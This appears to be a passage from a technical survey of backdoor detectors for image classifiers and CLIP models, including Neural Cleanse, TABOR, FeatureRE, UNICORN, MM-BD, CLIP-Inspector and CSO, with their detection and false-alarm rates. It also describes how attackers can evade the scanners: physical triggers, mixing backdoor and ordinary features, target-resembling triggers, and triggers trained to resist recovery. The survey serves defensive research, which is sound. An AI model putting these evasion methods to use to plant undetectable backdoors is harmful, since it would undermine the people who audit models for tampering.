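The ordinary backdoors were meant to be source-specific, but on traffic signs and TinyImageNet the patch also worked on at least 90% of the images it was not meant to affect. Neural Cleanse found the target about as often as it did for a backdoor that works from all labels. The strict backdoors were much harder to find.

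The CIFAR-10 result seems odd at first because the ordinary patch moved only about 58% of all the images (92% for one source label and 54% for eight others), far short of 99%. But the search doesn't have to return the attacker's patch. A slightly larger or more intense version may move the images that the planted patch doesn't, and it can still be far smaller than the triggers for other labels. This would also help explain why the scan found some of the strict backdoors.

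Spillover doesn't predict detection perfectly. A single brightened pixel spilled over to 86% of the other traffic signs, yet Neural Cleanse found its target in only 40% of scans. With the strict version, spillover dropped to 4% and the detection rate was 44%.

The same study tested both label scanning and pair scanning against strict backdoors for one source label on CIFAR-10. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis's pairwise method found the chessboard in 90% of scans and the single pixel in 84%, while Neural Cleanse found them in 42% and 10%. But the pairwise method found the opaque patch in only 12% of scans, compared with 48% for Neural Cleanse. Scanning the right pairs didn't help there because the method looks for changes added to the pixel values, whereas an opaque patch replaces them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the pairwise method had 100 clean images per label and Neural Cleanse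 had ten.

### Several triggers for one label

Planting more triggers for the same label doesn't hide the label. The smallest trigger that reaches it can be no larger than the smallest of the planted ones, so each additional trigger either leaves the label's size unchanged or reduces it. What the attacker gains is protection against repair, because the search returns one trigger per label and the defender may not know that there are others. (Backdoors with several different target labels are another matter, since they distort the outlier test.)

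Wang and colleagues tested a traffic-sign model with nine white squares as triggers, one in each corner, one at the middle of each edge and one in the centre. Each worked on more than 90% of images. A single scan found only one of them, but after three rounds of scanning and unlearning, every square worked on fewer than 5% of images.

Unlearning a white square in one place must have weakened the model's response to white squares elsewhere, which is plausible because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. The same procedure reduced every trigger's success rate to below 1% on MNIST, 4% on PubFig and 5% on YouTube Face.

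However, all nine squares had the same shape and colour, and triggers that look very different may not weaken together. A defender who continues until a scan finds nothing may also stop too early. In Guo and colleagues' test with two triggers, this rule would have left a working backdoor in the model because the second scan missed it.

### Physical objects

In most tests of backdoor detectors, researchers add the trigger to the image file digitally. A physical object is more practical for an attacker who can stand in front of a camera but can't alter its pictures. An early example was the Post-it note that Gu and colleagues put on a stop sign.

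In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven objects as triggers in face recognition: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary face tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, and 2,670 of these show one of the objects. Neural Cleanse performed poorly in their tests. Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely reason, since three of the researchers had also worked on Neural Cleanse.

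When a quarter of the training images were poisoned photographs, six of the seven objects caused one common network to identify at least 98% of test photographs as the target person. The rate for earrings was only 69%. Wenger and colleagues traced this to the earrings' position, because the model relies mainly on the middle of the face. Sunglasses and bandanas also worked less well when the researchers digitally moved them off the face.

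They then ran Neural Cleanse on backdoored models for the six successful objects, using each of the ten volunteers in turn as the target. It flagged 60% of the models for the dots, 30% for the tape, 10% for the sunglasses and none for the bandana or either tattoo. In total, it flagged ten of the 60 models. These figures may overstate its success, because they count any flagged model, whether or not the scan named the right person. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse flagged clean ten-label models in 28% of scans, so one flag in ten for the sunglasses is no evidence that it detected the backdoor.

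Real objects fit poorly with several of the method's assumptions. A bandana covers a large part of the face. The position, angle and lighting of any object change from one photograph to the next, so no fixed set of pixels matches it everywhere. But size and movement don't fully explain the results. The tattoos were small, about the size of the earrings, but the method never detected them. It detected the dots in most cases, even though they also moved with the face.

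Wenger and colleagues offer another explanation when discussing a different detector, which looks for unusual neuron activity. They found that photographs with the objects activated much the same neurons as photographs without them, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. They suspect that real objects, unlike a block of random pixels, resemble things the network already represents. If a model uses the same neurons to recognise a tattoo and ordinary facial features, the backdoor may not create a separate shortcut that a small patch can exploit. Nobody has shown that this is why Neural Cleanse missed the tattoos.

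The results for the dots suggest that *Blind Backdoors* goes slightly too far in claiming that physical triggers are undetectable by construction. A mask can't reproduce a sticker at every angle, but it doesn't need to if the model also responds to a flat patch of similar colour in a fixed place. Neural Cleanse has some chance of catching the trigger objects that look like such a patch.

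## Detectors that change the search or replace size

Later detectors still examine the labels one by one, but each replaces part of Neural Cleanse. K-Arm changes how the search divides its time between labels, and Ex-Ray checks the triggers after the search. Other methods change what the search penalises, where it looks for the trigger, or the measure they compare across labels.

### TABOR: penalties for triggers that look wrong

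To improve on Neural Cleanse, Guo and colleagues studied what its wrong triggers look like. They trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign model and ran the search on both without a size penalty. Many of the wrong triggers were scattered across the image or far too large. Others were compact and of a plausible size but covered the traffic sign itself. Even when the search found the planted trigger, the recovered version could extend well beyond it.

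Their method, TABOR, adds four penalties to the cross-entropy. Here, y is the candidate label, y_x is the true label of image x, and Δ′ = (1 − m) · Δ is the part of the pattern that the mask hides:

R₁ = λ₁ · E(m) + λ₂ · E(Δ′)

R₂ = λ₃ · s(m) + λ₄ · s(Δ′)

R₃ = λ₅ · ℓ(y_x, f((1 − m) · x))

R₄ = λ₆ · ℓ(y, f(m · Δ))

R₁ penalises large triggers. E adds the L1 and L2 norms, so this term resembles the size penalty in Neural Cleanse. R₂ penalises scattered triggers, because s adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. R₃ blacks out the area under the trigger and penalises the trigger if the model no longer classifies the rest of the image correctly. R₄ places the trigger alone on a black background and penalises it if the model does not output the candidate label. Guo and colleagues took the idea for R₄ from methods for explaining a model's predictions, which look for the smallest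 part of an image that produces the same prediction.

Suppose a trigger completely overwrites 16 pixels. Neural Cleanse gives it a size of 16 wherever the pixels are. If they are isolated pixels in the interior of the image, each differs from four neighbours, so s(m) is 64. If they form a solid 4 by 4 square in the interior, s(m) is 16. If the square is in a corner, s(m) is 8, because two of its sides lie on the edge of the image and have no neighbours to differ from.

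TABOR therefore favours compact triggers at the image's edge. R₃ adds to this preference, since the main object is usually in the middle. Guo and colleagues explicitly consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners, and exclude irregular triggers such as watermarks. They argue that a trigger in the middle could hide something important, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, and so change how people read the image too. R₃ still allows a small sticker on the object if the model can recognise the rest.

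The six weights start small. The search raises them when the trigger works often enough and lowers them when it doesn't, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts its single weight. Guo and colleagues tried two starting values for each weight, in every combination, and found that the results barely changed.

TABOR also replaces trigger size in the outlier test. For an image of d by d pixels, the score is

A = log(area / d²) + log(s / (d(d − 1))) − log p_attack − log p_crop − log p_alone

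Area is the number of pixels the trigger covers, and s is computed on the map of those pixels. The three accuracies are the share of stamped images that receive the candidate label, the share the model still classifies correctly after TABOR blacks out the trigger area, and the share that receive the candidate label from the trigger's important features alone. The MAD test then flags unusually low scores. With natural logarithms, 32 by 32 pixel images and perfect accuracies, the solid square in the corner scores −9.0 and the 16 isolated pixels score −6.9. Halving any of the accuracies raises the score as much as doubling the area.

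Guo and colleagues report that TABOR correctly distinguished backdoored from clean models in all their settings, but in backdoored models it typically flagged some uninfected labels too. They don't count this as a failure, since the verdict on the model is still right. But a score that often flags uninfected labels could also raise false alarms in clean models, and their main comparison has only one clean result per dataset. TABOR did better when they planted two backdoors with different target labels. It flagged only those two labels on traffic signs and ImageNet, while Neural Cleanse flagged only wrong labels on ImageNet.

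TABOR's assumptions also limit which attacks it can find. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) tested it on digit and traffic-sign models, both clean ones and ones with warping backdoors. TABOR caught five of 20 backdoored models and wrongly flagged four of 20 clean ones, so it did little better than chance.

### FeatureRE: looking for the trigger among the features

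Wang, Mei and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse, proposed searching inside the network instead. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the model after its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image x into features a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns the features into a label. FeatureRE applies the stamping formula to the features:

a′ = (1 − m) · a + m · t

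The mask m now selects features instead of pixels, and t holds the values that replace them. The replacement moves every image's features into the set

H = {a : m · a = m · t}

For example, if there are three features and the mask selects the third, with a replacement value of 7, H is the plane where the third feature equals 7 and the other two can take any value. Wang, Mei and colleagues call H a hyperplane, although strictly a hyperplane fixes only one coordinate or combination of coordinates, while H fixes every feature in the mask.

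The idea came from examining CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, including warping and image-specific triggers. In each model, most triggered images produced similar activity in the 3% of neurons most important to the backdoor, even though the images differed in other ways. So a warp that changes every photograph differently can still act as a fixed trigger inside the network.

A search over features alone could return values that no real image produces. To prevent this, FeatureRE trains a second network, F, to alter images, and sets t to the average features of the altered images. It then looks for the F and m that minimise the cross-entropy ℓ(y, B(a′)) under three limits:

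1. The mean squared difference between F(x) and x is at most 0.15, measured on normalised pixels. For CIFAR-10, this corresponds to a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255.
2. The selected features vary little from one altered image to another, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
3. The mask covers at most 5% of the features.

The algorithm alternates between improving F and m for up to 400 rounds. It then flags the candidate label if replacing the features produces that label for more than 80% of images.

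In FeatureRE, "size" means the share of features the trigger controls. The method sets separate limits on this share and on how much the image changes, instead of comparing them across labels. Each label passes or fails on its own, so in principle the method should also work when a model has only two labels or many infected ones. Its thresholds have to suit the model, though. When Wang, Mei and colleagues raised the limit on image change from 0.15 to 0.35, false alarms rose from one to three among 20 clean models. Overall accuracy stayed at 90% or above for every threshold they tried.

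They report an average detection accuracy of 93% across six combinations of attack and dataset. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack, so a scanner that labeled every model clean would score 50%.

| Trigger | FeatureRE | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 98% | 100% |
| Photo filter | 93% | 50% |
| Warping | 93% | 73% |
| Image-specific | 95% | 55% |

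K-Arm, which searches for patches in pixel space, did slightly better on patches. FeatureRE did far better on the other three triggers. It also uses K-Arm to schedule the search and Ex-Ray to discard universal adversarial patterns, so its results come from a combination of methods. A scan took about nine minutes for a CIFAR-10 model and two and a half hours for an ImageNet model with 200 labels. FeatureRE needs ten clean images per label, and its accuracy drops considerably with fewer.

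The selected features seem to matter to the backdoor. When Wang, Mei and colleagues reversed their sign as a repair, the average attack success rate fell from 96.76% to 0.26%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

FeatureRE assumes that the backdoor uses features largely separate from those the model uses for ordinary recognition. An attacker can try to break this separation during training. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added a loss term that mixes the two sets of features, FeatureRE's detection accuracy dropped to 65%. The model's clean accuracy was also lower than with an ordinary patch backdoor (87% compared with 94%), as was the attack's success rate (94% compared with nearly 100%). The separation may also be weak when no one tries to break it, as it seemed to be for tattoos and other physical triggers.

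### UNICORN: learning a space where the trigger is simple

FeatureRE tests whether a backdoor exists by replacing features inside the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, return to changing the image, but first convert it into a different representation:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

The function φ converts the image into the new representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. Changing the representation can make the mask smaller. For example, a faint ripple across a photograph changes nearly every pixel, so a pixel mask has to be large. But if φ lists how strongly each spatial frequency is present in the image, most of the ripple appears in a few entries, which a small mask can cover.

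The right representation isn't known in advance, so UNICORN trains one neural network to act as φ and another as φ⁻¹ while searching for m and t. Applying φ and then φ⁻¹ must leave an image almost unchanged. The mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed image, and the structural similarity score (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) between the stamped image and the original must be above 0.85.

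UNICORN also sets a condition on the model's internal features. It selects up to 10% of them as the backdoor's features, takes their values from a triggered image, and combines them with the remaining features of a different image. The model should still output the target label. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, recovered triggers worked on 94% of test images with this condition and 65% without it.

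UNICORN measures trigger size as the share of entries replaced in the learned representation. This is a poor measure for comparing labels, because each search learns a new representation, and a mask covering 10% of one may change the image far more than a mask covering 10% of another. A flexible network could also produce a large visible change from a few entries, so limiting the mask does little to restrict the trigger unless the search also limits visual change.

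Across eight attacks, nine network architectures and two datasets, UNICORN's recovered triggers succeeded on 95.60% of images on average. This figure measures how well the triggers work in backdoored models, not how accurately UNICORN tells those models from clean ones, though Reese and colleagues cite it in calling UNICORN a robust solution. For the same CIFAR-10 network, UNICORN's triggers worked on more than 99% of images for both the warping attack and Bpp, while Neural Cleanse's worked on 62% and 56%. A search this flexible may also find working triggers for labels that have no backdoor.

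Yang and colleagues found many such false alarms. They flagged a model if, for any label, UNICORN recovered a trigger that worked on more than 90% of images. By this rule, clean CIFAR-10 models passed in only 52% of scans and clean traffic-sign models in 46%. UNICORN found the target of an opaque patch in 54% of CIFAR-10 scans, whereas its developers had reported 95% detection accuracy for that attack. The developers had poisoned 5% of the training images, compared with 0.1% in Yang and colleagues' test. The lower rate may explain the missed backdoors, but it can't explain the false alarms on clean models.

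### MM-BD: comparing margins without a trigger

*MM-BD* (2022) removes the recovered trigger altogether. For each label t, it looks for the input that the model assigns to t by the widest margin:

M_t = max over z of [g_t(z) − max over k ≠ t of g_k(z)]

Here, g_k(z) is the model's score for label k before conversion to a probability. The input z can be any image, including one that looks like noise. The method then flags a label if its largest margin is unusually high compared with those of the other labels.

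Yang and colleagues explain that models tend to overfit to the trigger, so an input containing trigger-like features can raise the target label's score unusually far above the others. The search does not modify a photograph, so there is no mask to measure. It needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the trigger's form or the number of source labels, but it gives the user no trigger to inspect. The method's developers also offer a separate way to repair the model, which does need a few clean images.

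In Yang and colleagues' tests, MM-BD found the target of warping backdoors in 90% of scans on CIFAR-10, 88% on traffic signs and 100% on TinyImageNet, more often than Neural Cleanse on all three. But with the faint chessboard trigger, it found the target in only 10% of scans on traffic signs and 28% on TinyImageNet, far less often than Neural Cleanse. It also wrongly flagged clean models in 14–24% of scans.

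MM-BD replaces the assumption that the trigger is small with the assumption that a backdoor produces larger margins than ordinary features do. This assumption can fail in a clean model if one label has very distinctive images. It can also fail if the model learned the backdoor weakly, because the target label's margin may not stand out. MM-BD never found the target when the chessboard trigger worked on only one source label and the attacker had trained the model to ignore it on others.

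### CLIP-Inspector: fixing the size and comparing success

CLIP-Inspector also maximises a margin, but it limits how much the search can change each image. Jindal and colleagues designed it for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each label and picking the closest. Developers can adapt CLIP to a task by training a small extra network that adjusts the descriptions for each image, without changing CLIP's image and text encoders. An attacker who controls this training can plant a backdoor in the small network. One such attack, BadCLIP, uses a pattern that covers the whole image but changes each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 levels.

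To look for such a trigger, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, search for a single change δ to add to every image. For a candidate label c, they solve

max over δ:  average over x of [l_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of l_k(x + δ)],  with every value of |δ| at most 4/255

where l_k is the similarity between the image and the description of label k. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs unrelated to the candidate labels and stops after 32 steps. The scanner then adds δ to other photographs and measures how many the model assigns to c.

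Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate at 99% and compares trigger sizes, whereas CLIP-Inspector sets a fixed limit on the size of the change and compares how often the trigger succeeds. For models trained on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the triggers CLIP-Inspector found for the infected label succeeded on 73–99% of images. In the clean model, no label's trigger succeeded on more than 34%.

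The final score combines the success rate with the average loss during the search, since the loss should fall quickly if there is a backdoor to find:

S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

Each z is the distance from the average over all labels, in standard deviations. CLIP-Inspector standardises S in the same way and flags the model if the highest value is at least 2. With n labels, no standardised value can exceed √(n − 1), so this test can't flag a model with four labels or fewer. CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged only one of ten clean models, although with 50 labels a fixed threshold of 2 could raise many false alarms by chance. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold using models known to be clean or backdoored, where possible.

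The CLIP-Inspector evaluation used one clean model and four backdoored ones on each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly and identified the target label in 37 of the 40 backdoored ones. Its AUC was 0.973, while Neural Cleanse's was 0.495, no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse identified only four of the 40 target labels and wrongly flagged 140 labels. It also took six hours to scan 50 labels, while CLIP-Inspector took less than one hour.

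The mask sizes for Caltech101 give a more favourable picture of the Neural Cleanse search. Each of these masks worked on more than 99% of images:

| Model | Mask size for the attacker's label | Largest mask for any other label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,875 | 17,354 | 57% |
| BadCLIP backdoor | 3,836 | 17,530 | 22% |
| Blended backdoor | 575 | 20,204 | 3% |
| SIBA backdoor (sparse, faint changes) | 2,861 | 17,157 | 17% |
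| Warping backdoor | 4,896 | 18,049 | 27% |

Jindal and colleagues conclude that mask size does not clearly separate clean from backdoored models. Even in the clean model, the label they used for comparison had a mask 7,479 smaller than the largest. But Neural Cleanse measures from the median mask, not the largest, so this gap doesn't show that the label was an outlier. The mask for the attacker's label was smaller in all four backdoored models than in the clean one, so the search did respond to the backdoors, yet the outlier test flagged only one of the four. On this dataset, at least, the outlier test may have failed more than the search. Jindal and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse for only five passes over the images, and a longer search might have shrunk the masks further.

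CLIP-Inspector assumes that some change of at most four levels per pixel value can activate the backdoor. The planted trigger itself can be stronger. The blended trigger in these tests changed some pixel values by at least 40 levels, and CLIP-Inspector found its target in all ten models. But none of the four attacks used a small opaque patch, so the tests don't show how well the method works on the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was designed for.

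The recovered triggers also helped repair the models. Training on images stamped with the recovered trigger but correctly labeled reduced the average attack success rate from 84% to 6%. The same training reduced it only to 47% with a trigger recovered for a wrong label, and to 53% with random noise. The trigger recovered for the target label must therefore share something specific with the planted one.

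Jindal and colleagues also tried to evade their own scanner. They trained BadCLIP models to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered copies of it, which should make the trigger harder to recover. CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten models, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 64%.

### Suppressing a label's ordinary features

An uninfected label's distinctive features can distort both trigger sizes and margins. Yang and colleagues (2025) address this with class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), which adds a penalty to existing detectors for using the candidate label's ordinary features in the search. This should make an uninfected label much harder to reach, while an infected label should remain reachable through its backdoor.

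They explain the idea with a linear classifier, whose score for label k on input u is the product w_k · u. In suitable linear classifiers, the weights w_k are a sum of training images with label k, each multiplied by a non-negative number. The target label's weights also include a contribution from the poisoned images. If u has length 1, its highest possible score for label k is the length of w_k.

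Suppose an uninfected label has weights of length 5 because its images are very distinctive. The target label's weights have an ordinary part of length 3 and a backdoor part of length 2 at right angles, so their total length is √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6. The uninfected label reaches the higher score, so the scanner flags the wrong label. If the scanner allows only inputs at right angles to the label's own clean images, the uninfected label's highest score falls to 0, but the target still reaches 2 through its backdoor.

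For a neural network, Yang and colleagues approximate this in two steps. They first learn a mask v_t over the features of candidate label t. It keeps the features that let the model recognise clean images of t, and leaves out those from which the model can't recognise them. They then penalise any resemblance between these features and those of a stamped image x′:

C_t(x′) = average over clean images u of label t of max(0, cos(A(x′), v_t · A(u)))

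A gives the model's internal features, as before. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Negative values add no penalty.

With this penalty, the loss for Neural Cleanse becomes

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m| + μ · C_y(x′)

where μ is the weight of the new penalty. A natural trigger that works by imitating a deer's antlers should now cost more, because it activates the features of real deer. The search may need a larger mask to reach "deer" some other way. A planted white square costs little extra if the model recognises it through separate features. Ex-Ray makes a related comparison after the search, whereas CSO changes which trigger the search finds.

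The table shows results with and without CSO for backdoors that work from all other labels. The share of targets found is a simple average over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and seven on TinyImageNet. The pairwise method is the one Xiang, Miller and Kesidis introduced in 2019.

| Detector and measure | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse: targets found | 55% → 69% | 64% → 73% | 58% → 64% |
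| Neural Cleanse: clean models passed | 72% → 70% | 62% → 74% | 10% → 28% |
| Pairwise method: targets found | 45% → 56% | 60% → 70% | 43% → 61% |
| Pairwise method: clean models passed | 62% → 72% | 42% → 66% | 100% → 100% |
| MM-BD: targets found | 72% → 85% | 64% → 83% | 69% → 82% |
| MM-BD: clean models passed | 86% → 96% | 76% → 86% | 78% → 88% |

CSO improved the average detection rate of every detector on every dataset, usually while reducing false alarms. For Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, detection of warping backdoors rose from 26% to 54%, and detection of image-specific ones rose from 44% to 74%. Some individual results got slightly worse. For example, MM-BD's detection of warping on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 88%, but that is a difference of one scan in 50, which is too small to mean much. Even with CSO, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged clean TinyImageNet models in 72% of scans.

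The largest gains were on some of the strict source-specific backdoors. MM-BD's detection of the chessboard trigger that worked only on images from one CIFAR-10 label rose from 0% to 66%. Part of MM-BD's improvement comes from the ten clean images per label that the penalty requires, since the original method uses none.

CSO works best when the backdoor and the target label use different features. Yang and colleagues measured how much these features overlap in the last convolutional layer of CIFAR-10 models. For the opaque patch, triggered images had a similarity of 0.32 to the target's ordinary features, compared with 0.56 for clean images of the target. For Bpp, the two figures were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.73. MM-BD with CSO found 92% of the target labels for the patch but only 36% for Bpp. Overlap doesn't fully determine the result, since the method found 84% of the targets for image-specific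 triggers, which had similarities of 0.58 and 0.74.

An attacker could try to increase this overlap by using a picture of the target as the trigger. Yang and colleagues tested this by blending pieces of a dog's face into other CIFAR-10 images and training models to label them as dogs. MM-BD with CSO found the target in at least 90% of scans, even at 80% opacity. The experiment covered only one target label, but it suggests that a backdoor can leave a distinctive trace even when its trigger resembles the target.

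### The methods side by side

The running times below come from different computers and models, so they are only a rough guide to relative speed. FeatureRE and UNICORN check each label against a fixed limit instead of comparing labels with each other.

| Method | Quantity compared across labels | Trigger types covered | Data needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Size of the smallest mask found at 99% success | Mainly small, fixed patches | Labelled clean images | 6 hours for 50 labels of a CLIP model |
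| TABOR | Score combining area, smoothness and three accuracies | Compact shapes and symbols near a corner | Labelled clean images | One full search per label |
| FeatureRE | None; success after replacing features must exceed 80% | Patches, filters, warping and image-specific triggers | Ten clean images per label | 9 minutes for 10 labels; 2.5 hours for 200 |
| UNICORN | None; trigger success must exceed 90% in Yang and colleagues' tests | Patches, blends, filters, warping and Bpp | Ten clean images per label | Too slow for Yang and colleagues' tests with 40 labels |
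| MM-BD | Largest margin that any input reaches | Any type in principle; weak on some faint patterns | None | One search per label |
| CLIP-Inspector | Success rate and loss for changes of at most 4/255 | Faint patterns, blends and warping; small opaque patches untested | 1,000 unlabelled, unrelated images | Under 1 hour for 50 labels of a CLIP model |
| CSO added to a detector | Same as the original detector | Same types, with better average detection | Ten clean images per label for Neural Cleanse and MM-BD | Slightly longer than the original detector |
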